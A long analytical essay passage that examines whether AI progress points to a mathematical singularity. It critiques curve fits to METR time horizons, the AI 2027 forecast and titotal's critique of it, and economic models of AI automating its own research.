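Six months is also too short to distinguish such curves. In the table above, the February values, six months after the last reading used, lie between 6 and 10 hours for q = 3, 4 and 5 and the exponential. METR's margins of error for values of that size are wider than this range. The winning pair of lines also had an advantage, because Epoch chose where to divide the models after seeing that reasoning models had done better.

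A single jump in AI progress would not lead to a singularity, which requires continuing acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

### S-curves and an early ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past.

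Ge and colleagues' error figures have the same flaw as the forum post's. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they fitted the S-curve to raw horizons and the exponential to logarithms. They acknowledge that such comparisons are not fair and that they evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast.

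The S-curve implied a ceiling, however. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling had to be below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not in the paper's data, had already roughly reached that limit. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the paper and more than doubled it.

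Their more detailed model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. The fit puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. They prove that a product of S-curves spaced out in time can look exponential until the last one flattens. An exponential forecast would then assume that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. This argument does not depend on the fitted dates, so it survives the failure of the simple S-curve. The detailed model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then begins to level off. METR's November update is some evidence against that timing.

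In May 2026 Scott Alexander replied to arguments of this kind in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 km/h, but objects that forecasters tend to place the bend at the time they make the forecast. For example, official forecasts predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, and United Nations projections repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise.

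When nobody understands the process behind a trend, Alexander suggests assuming that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. The current trend in AI began around 2019, so this rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

This default is a sensible response to a claim that growth will stop now, but it is a poor guide to acceleration. Applied in 1960 to two thousand years of accelerating population growth, it would have given about a 0.5% chance that the acceleration would end within ten years, but it ended within a few. The rule also cannot apply to a true hyperbola once less time remains until t_c than has passed since the trend began. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than relying on the rule.

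### A Tuesday in 2034

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen's half-joking post of February 2026, predicts a singularity in 2034 and includes a countdown to it in milliseconds. Pedersen used five data series: scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major releases; the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour; and the share of code written by the assistant Copilot.

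Pedersen fitted a hyperbola with q = 1 and a constant, k/(t_c − t) + c, to each of five series. All five shared one t_c, and each had its own k and c. The combined fit kept improving as t_c moved later, so the best date was always the latest one the program was allowed to try.

The cause is that a very distant hyperbola is practically a straight line. When t_c is large,

k/(t_c − t) ≈ k/t_c + (k/t_c²)·t,

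and since k and c are free, they can match any straight line. With five years of data and t_c 20 years after the last reading, the curve is 56% steeper at the end of the data than at the start. With t_c 100 years away it is 10% steeper, and with 1,000 years 1%. If the data are close to a straight line, each later date fits slightly better than the one before. Doubling the search range would have moved the "singularity" to the new edge.

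Pedersen recognised this and changed the rule so that a series counted only if its R-squared peaked at a date inside the search range. Only the count of papers had such a peak, so it alone determined the date. When Pedersen removed it, the date returned to the edge of the range. Removing any other series did not change the date. On 11 February Pedersen corrected three wrong MMLU scores, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

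The new rule is better than reporting the edge of the search, but a peak is weak evidence of a singularity. Random errors bend a straight line slightly upwards about half the time, and the fit then peaks at a finite date, though that date may be beyond the search range. Copilot's share has only two data points, so a hyperbola with any singularity date fits it perfectly. If the other four series were straight lines with independent errors, at least one would have a peak 94% of the time.

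The number of papers may well be curving upwards, but an exponential would also produce a peak. A hyperbola with q = 1 and an added constant bends like an exponential when t_c is about 2.9 doubling times after the middle of the data. If papers doubled every three years, the fit would put t_c nearly nine years after that midpoint, even though exponential growth has no singularity. Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with straight lines.

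Pedersen interprets t_c, which falls in 2034, as the time by which the current pattern must break, not as a date when the number of papers will become infinite. Pedersen also concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The data do not support the claim about machines. MMLU scores and Copilot's share can't exceed 100%, so they must eventually flatten however fast AI improves. For the amount of text per dollar, Pedersen fitted the logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth.

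## The shrinking doubling times in AI 2027

In the best-known forecast based on METR's time horizons, the singularity comes from an assumption instead of a fit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading AI company in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the modelling behind that date in *Timelines Forecast*, which forecasts when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

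### Ten per cent off every doubling

The simpler of their two models extends METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate. It starts at 15 minutes, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of human work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months.

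Lifland gave a 45% chance that the later doublings would keep taking the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

As the first section showed, doublings that each take 10% less time than the last add up to ten times the first, here 45 months, and give a hyperbola with q of about 6.6. The horizon after t months is therefore

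H = 15 minutes × (45/(45 − t))^6.6.

If the months are counted from April 2025, H becomes infinite at the start of 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic did not publish this date as a forecast. They measured time in months of progress at the 2024 rate and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research, which makes every point on the curve arrive earlier. They also added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released.

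The shrinking doubling times make little difference at first. After 18 months, the curve gives a horizon of 7.2 hours, compared with 4 hours if every doubling took 4.5 months.

### Which inputs move the date

The table shows how long the curve takes to reach Lifland's 10-year horizon before those adjustments. Each row changes one input. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Change | Months to required horizon | Months to infinity |
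|---|---|---|
| none | 36.9 | 45 |
| start at 7.5 minutes | 37.7 | 45 |
| start at 30 minutes | 36.0 | 45 |
| require 1,200 years instead of 10 | 41.1 | 45 |
| each doubling 5% shorter | 51.0 | 90 |
| each doubling 15% shorter | 27.9 | 30 |
| first doubling takes 2.5 months | 20.5 | 25 |
| first doubling takes 9 months | 73.8 | 90 |
| doublings do not shorten | 73.3 | never |

Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling to a sequence of about 16, and by then the doublings are so short that the extra one takes less than a month. Raising the required horizon 120-fold delays the date by only four months, compared with 31 months if the doublings did not shorten. Lifland's very large uncertainty about the required horizon therefore hardly affects the date this curve predicts.

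The 10% matters much more. Changing it to 5% delays reaching the required horizon by 14 months, and changing it to 15% brings that date forward by nine. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no range for this number in April 2025. When Lifland added one in May, his median forecast moved by only about a month, presumably because smaller and larger values roughly cancelled out. A range like this mainly affects the spread of the dates.

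### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. The general complaint was that people should not base decisions on a model without "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation". AI Futures Project quoted this complaint in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published late in 2025. It replied that people have to make decisions about the future of AI anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

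titotal pointed out that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. It would make no difference if AI could so far do only tasks of 15 nanoseconds. AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. An AI with a horizon of 7.5 minutes would then need 5 months for its next doubling, and infinity would be 50 months away. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 16 years and infinity would be 163 years away.

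This answers the objection well, but each month of error in the first doubling time moves the predicted date of the singularity by ten months.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that the version with shrinking doublings matched METR's earlier readings poorly. It even implied that AI had slowed research down in the past. AI Futures Project traced most of this to a bug. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder. Halfway between the two, the code used their geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

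Fixing the bug moved the median forecast later by nine months. It also made the curve with shrinking doubling times fit the past much better, though AI Futures Project attributes this partly to luck, since it had not checked the fit before publishing.

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three parameters, and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months, so a better fit would not have settled the matter. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

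titotal also complained about a graph on the AI 2027 website that did not come from the model. AI Futures Project had meant to draw a simplified curve on which each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, which would have had a singularity. It later found that the code instead made the logarithm of the horizon follow e^(0.395·t^1.15), apart from a change of scale. That formula is finite at every date, so the published curve had no singularity. The curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but reached about the same height by the start of 2027.

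### The argument from infinite horizons

titotal thought that Lifland and Jurkovic had given too much weight to shrinking doublings. AI Futures Project conceded that it had argued for them poorly, and withdrew one argument from a footnote, but concluded that it should have given them more than 45%.

Its main reason is that AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted whether this would make the horizon infinite, because METR counts how often an AI succeeds, not how often it beats a person. If the AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%.

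In its reply, AI Futures Project considers three possibilities for such an AI. Its success rate could rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% only for extremely long tasks. The horizon is infinite in the first two cases, which AI Futures Project considers much more likely than the third. An exponential can't become infinite after a finite amount of progress, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

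To support this, Lifland imagines human coders working 100 times as fast. If a coder has a 2% chance of completing a task in the normal time, 100 independent attempts have a 1 − 0.98^100 = 87% chance of at least one success. This holds for tasks of any length, as long as the chance per attempt stays near 2% and the coder can recognise a correct result.

The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a coder who lacks a crucial idea may fail in the same way every time, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks.

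Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, it could grow exponentially until shortly before then. AI Futures Project accepts this possibility but expects a more gradual acceleration, because long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. An AI with these skills for a 1,000-year project already has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which transfers less well between tasks.

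Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly argues that 50% time horizons on software tasks with easy-to-check results are already growing faster than exponentially, because an AI can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes. That is less likely to work on other tasks, where AI systems often have trouble recognising their mistakes.

Neither argument establishes how much shorter each doubling should be. AI Futures Project admits that it spent little time comparing formulas before publishing and used a simple one. Lifland later estimated from his own coding experience how hard different doublings should be, without seeing what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%.

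If each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after about 14 times the first doubling time. If each takes 30% less, it does so after only 3.3 times. Lifland concluded that the formula accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he kept it because he had found nothing better that was equally simple.

### How the forecast dates moved

Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, according to the time-horizon model and its successor, moved several years later during 2025:

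| Version | Median |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 |
| May 2025, with the bug fixed | November 2029 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 2032 |

The largest change in May was to allow for diminishing returns to software research, which added 13 months. Lifland also changed when doubling times could start to shrink, which added another five months. They now shrank from the start in only a quarter of the simulations, and became more likely to start shrinking as horizons grew. With these changes and the bug fix, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

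(His overall forecasts were more cautious than the first model. In April 2025 his own median was 2030, and Kokotajlo's was 2028.)

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models in December. With every input at its median, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they did not. The new model gives December 2031, five years later than January 2027. A smaller speed-up of research before AI automates coding accounts for about two of those years. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for about one year, the need for computing power to run experiments for another, and revised estimates of other inputs for the last.

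The revision left the singularity almost unchanged. AI Futures Project's median estimate is now that each doubling is 8% easier than the last, rather than 10%, so the curve reaches infinity after 12.5 times the length of the first doubling. It had also raised its median for the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. At a constant rate of progress, the curve would then reach infinity in about six years, compared with less than four in the original.

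The first doubling time remained hard to determine. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Measuring from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February gives a doubling time of about 7 months, while measuring from 1 April, when the original simulation starts, gives 5.3 months. (AI Futures Project gives about 4 months from the April start, apparently because it counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2.) Under the original 10% rule, the choice of start date alone would move the date when the curve reaches infinity by more than a year.

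In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder, so the dates are not directly comparable with those in the table. In a later update that year, AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

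### What infinity means in the revised model

The December 2025 model has a singularity by default, though users can choose an exponential instead. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing power that developers would need to match a given AI using the training methods of a fixed date. The horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute, so the date of the singularity depends on how quickly developers reach that amount. If progress stalled below it, the horizon would stay finite.

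The choice of curve still matters a lot. If Kokotajlo uses an exponential and keeps his other settings, his date for an automated coder moves five years later, to 2034. If he also assumes that the recent doubling time of about four months will continue, the date becomes 2030.

AI Futures Project takes an infinite horizon to mean that AI outperforms people at coding tasks of any length. Such an AI would still have finite abilities, like Ord's perfectly reliable machine. The project expects Epoch's Capabilities Index to level off at the limits of intelligence. After the automated coder arrives, the model no longer uses time horizons, and its forecasts depend mainly on how good AI becomes at choosing and interpreting experiments.

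A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called superexponential trends "unphysical" and preferred an exponential. This objection is stronger against infinite populations or prices than against an infinite time horizon, because a time horizon only compares AI with people.

Kokotajlo himself doubts that the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is the start of a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Scores on other tests also rose faster, including tests he does not expect to follow such a curve. He thinks a more likely cause is that companies expanded reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, at a pace they cannot sustain. He also worries that METR will have stopped measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much to build and test. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were following such a curve or still growing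 exponentially.

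## Whether AI that speeds up AI research implies a singularity

A fitted curve can show that growth has accelerated, but a causal model can also predict when the acceleration should continue. For AI, the proposed cause is a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Feedback alone does not imply a singularity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips. Better chips run better chip-design tools, but computing speed has still grown roughly exponentially.

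### Faster computers that design faster computers

In Solomonoff's 1985 model, described in the first section, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and the singularity comes after four. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and it runs on the computers it improves, so each doubling makes it work twice as fast and halves the time to the next doubling.

The four years begin when AI takes over the research. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives a wide range of dates for self-improving AI, from 1991 to 2045. If the doublings had started then, the singularity would fall between 1995 and 2049. The paper's abstract describes the outcome as "extremely rapid technological growth" and does not mention infinity.

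The model assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each instead needs 50% more than the last, researchers who are twice as fast take three quarters as long. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.1 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes two years, and growth is exponential.

The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that a singularity does not require speed to double with each generation of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design and the nth works n² times as fast. The design times are 2 years, 2/4, 2/9 and so on, which add up to 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are 2, 1, 2/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity, and the thousandth generation arrives after 15 years. According to *The Dynamics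 of Intelligence Explosions*, Moravec found the dividing line between the two cases at n·ln n·ln(ln n)…, the same border as in the blow-up condition.

Neither model fits real chips well. Each doubling has required more labour and capital than the last, and factories need time to make a new chip, however quickly someone designs it.

### When returns to research are high enough

Recent models mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

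dA/dt = k·L^s·A^(1−b).

In models of AI, A is usually software efficiency, meaning how much research work the software can do with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent s is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number b represents ideas getting harder to find.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent of A is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. If AI does the research, the labour supply grows with efficiency. With computing power C, it is L = C·A, and the equation becomes

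dA/dt = k·C^s·A^(1+s−b).

This is the hyperbolic growth law with ε = s − b. If C stays constant, there is a singularity only if s > b, meaning the return s/b is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^s, while the harder problems that remain divide it by 2^b. Solomonoff's model is the case where s = 1 and b = 0.

Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, since the number of AI researchers becomes infinite while their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the same feature makes the model too generous, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better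 AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Tadepalli's alternative builds on work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who modelled production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. AI research also consists of many tasks, and people must do the ones AI cannot. If the tasks complement each other, even an unlimited amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

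With the degree of complementarity that Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output to less than six times what people produce alone. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about 370 times, and with 99% it is about 130,000 times. A few remaining human tasks therefore severely limit progress at any given moment, but the limit rises quickly as their share shrinks.

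A singularity then requires both the efficiency return and the capability return to be above 1. The efficiency return measures how quickly the supply of AI labour grows with research effort, and the capability return measures how quickly the ceiling rises. The model can reach a singularity even though AI never completely takes over the last tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizons and an assumption about how common very long tasks are. He takes the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies.

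| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of them, so it is the more likely obstacle to an explosion. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

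These intervals are too wide to predict a useful date. In the simpler equation above, with s = 0.5 and efficiency tripling each year when AI takes over the research, a return of 2.52 puts the singularity three years later, a return of 1.07 puts it 28 years later, and a return of 0.45 gives no singularity.

The 49% is also not quite the probability of a singularity, because it covers only uncertainty about the inputs to one model. That model leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, and having too little for either could stop the loop even if both returns were high enough.

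### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

A more immediate question is whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call acceleration of this kind self-sustaining and reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

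Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- how much algorithms improve with research effort
- how much effective research effort rises with AI capabilities
- how much capabilities rise with better algorithms

The product of the three elasticities has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They measure capabilities by the exponential of Epoch's Capabilities Index and estimate the third elasticity at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

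The only evidence given for the actual productivity gain per point is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

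Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. Both points suggest that the true return is below 9%.

But 9% is an average, and they expect the return to be rising. If productivity had not changed over the first eight points and had quadrupled over the last eight, the recent return would be 19%, which is above the threshold. Their other inputs matter as much. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold, which by itself would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Another estimate on their list, 2.5-fold, would raise the threshold to about 18%.

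In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. That is a fair reading of the numbers. The calculation is most useful for identifying what AI companies would have to measure, such as how much each new model speeds up complete research projects.

Rapid AI progress does not by itself imply a singularity, because it can come from more spending on computers and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the growing difficulty of that research. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid even while the number is below 1.

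### Feedback through the wider economy

Better AI systems can also speed up their own improvement by earning more money, which pays for more chips, data and experiments. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if this economic loop and the loops between fields of research are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of research in other sectors is automated.

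The simulation shows that the loops can combine to produce a singularity, but its six-year figure assumes that degree of automation and is not a calendar date. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's capability condition also requires AI to take over tasks quickly enough.

The research organisation Forethought estimates that the software loop has roughly a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration on its own, compared with 65% for the loop that improves chip technology and 80% for the one that produces more chips. These estimates are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. They concern only acceleration, and growth can accelerate without becoming infinite at a finite date.

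Trammell and Korinek reach a similar ranking for economic growth in their review of the literature. If machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was already approaching a "Singularity", a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply as ever faster improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* quotes a version of Nordhaus's model in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and computers can replace labour fairly easily. In this version, capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth accelerates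 even though the rate of innovation never changes.

That model need not have a singularity in the mathematical sense. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of output, the growth rate of capital eventually rises by about 10% a year. Capital then grows double-exponentially, like the solution of dx/dt = x·ln x, so it stays finite at every date.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, including that productivity growth should be speeding up and that capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. Productivity growth was instead slowing, and the best estimates contradicted four of the six predictions. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary, reports that he concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

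These tests are good evidence that the economy was not already on such a path, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. The working paper dates from 2015, before AI systems could do much research, and an acceleration confined to AI software might not appear in national productivity figures until late. In a model with a boundary, the economy can also look ordinary until it reaches the boundary.

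### Loops that take time

In all the equations above, any improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Capability can rise only by a finite amount in a finite number of loops, so it can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many loops finish before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when the times the loops take add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

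Suppose the first loop takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3 and so on, and capability doubles with each loop. The infinite series of loops takes 24 months in total. The table compares this with the same process when no loop can take less than one month.

| Loops completed | Capability | Month, no minimum | Month, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
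| 4 | 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.25 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 23.63 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23.98 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 23.9998 | 35.5 |
| infinitely many | infinite | 24 | never |

At month 24, capability without the minimum is infinite, while capability with it has grown only 32-fold. Growth with the minimum is still fast, since capability doubles another 12 times over the following year, a further 4,096-fold increase.

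Without a minimum loop time, the thirtieth loop would take less than a tenth of a second. Much smaller gains per loop could still lead to a singularity. If capability started at 1 and each loop added 1 instead of doubling it, capability would be 11 after ten loops, 17 hours before the end of month 24. It would pass every finite number in those 17 hours.

If every loop takes the same amount of time, capability cannot reach infinity by a finite date, however large the gain from each loop. Suppose each loop takes six months and squares capability, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The average doubling time is 6 months in the first loop, then 3, 1.5 and 0.75. This resembles Solomonoff's model, but each loop also contains twice as many doublings as the last, so the doublings in each loop still take six months in total and there is no singularity. The AI 2027 curve, on which every doubling takes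 10% less time than the last, can therefore reach infinity only if the length of the loops that produce it shrinks towards zero.

Ord thinks that is very unlikely. Redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, but improving a model's initial training takes months, and designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. The longest loop he lists would not finish once in the six years that Davidson and colleagues simulate.

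He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the loops, then become exponential at a much faster rate once the loops could get no shorter, and eventually level off. A hyperbola could fit the accelerating phase well even if nothing special happened on the date it predicted.

This is a strong argument against literal infinity but a weaker one against using continuous equations before t_c. A company works on many improvements at once and can use some of them immediately, so AI progress may have no clear generations. Ord accepts that this is true of some loops. In his example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, feedback makes the sound louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, and a smooth curve describes this well enough for most purposes. Continuous equations fail when growth within a single loop becomes large, which happens close to t_c.

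Even a constant speed-up could matter a great deal. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that it is a credible possibility.

### What becomes infinite

Whether a singularity would matter depends on what the model measures, as with Ord's perfectly reliable machine in the first section. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a year. On average it fails once in 10 tasks now, once in 20 after five years and once in 100 after nine. The average number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola with q = 1 and becomes infinite after ten years, when the system completes every task correctly.

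Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the first mathematical description had a singularity that later turned out to come from the choice of coordinates. He thinks METR's time horizon is similar, because it could become infinite while the system still lacked abilities that METR's test does not cover. A longer horizon also does not necessarily make the research loop faster, because it measures the length of tasks, not the speed of the work.

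Other changes of measure, such as taking a logarithm, change how fast progress appears to be but do not remove or create a singularity. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, which is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too.

Capabilities could also stay finite even if algorithms reached a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is fixed, capability stops at T² even if A becomes infinite. Similarly, if two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI can improve just one of them, perfecting that one only doubles overall efficiency.

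They think an acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than for AI capabilities in general. A company could therefore observe a real, self-sustaining acceleration in its algorithms while most of the economy changed much more slowly.

### What measurements today can establish

Cunningham and colleagues' condition describes how strong the feedback is at one moment. They say it can hold now and fail later, which would produce only a temporary spurt. Even if it held permanently, it would not guarantee a singularity. Under dx/dt = x·ln x, a 1% increase in x always raises the speed of growth by more than 1%, yet x never becomes infinite. The same is true of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on.

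Tadepalli uses a stricter definition, in which the growth rate must keep rising by at least some fixed proportion as technology improves. This excludes x·ln x, and in his model growth meets the definition exactly when it leads to a singularity. But this equivalence depends on his assumption that the exponents stay the same at every level of technology, including levels far beyond any observed.

Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also wants to know how the elasticity is changing and how far companies can shorten their loops, and suggests requiring them to report generation times for the main stages of training. Even complete records of past loops might not be enough to predict an explosion. In the example with loops of 12, 6 and 3 months, the versions with and without a one-month minimum are identical until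 month 22.5, about six weeks before the version without a minimum becomes infinite.
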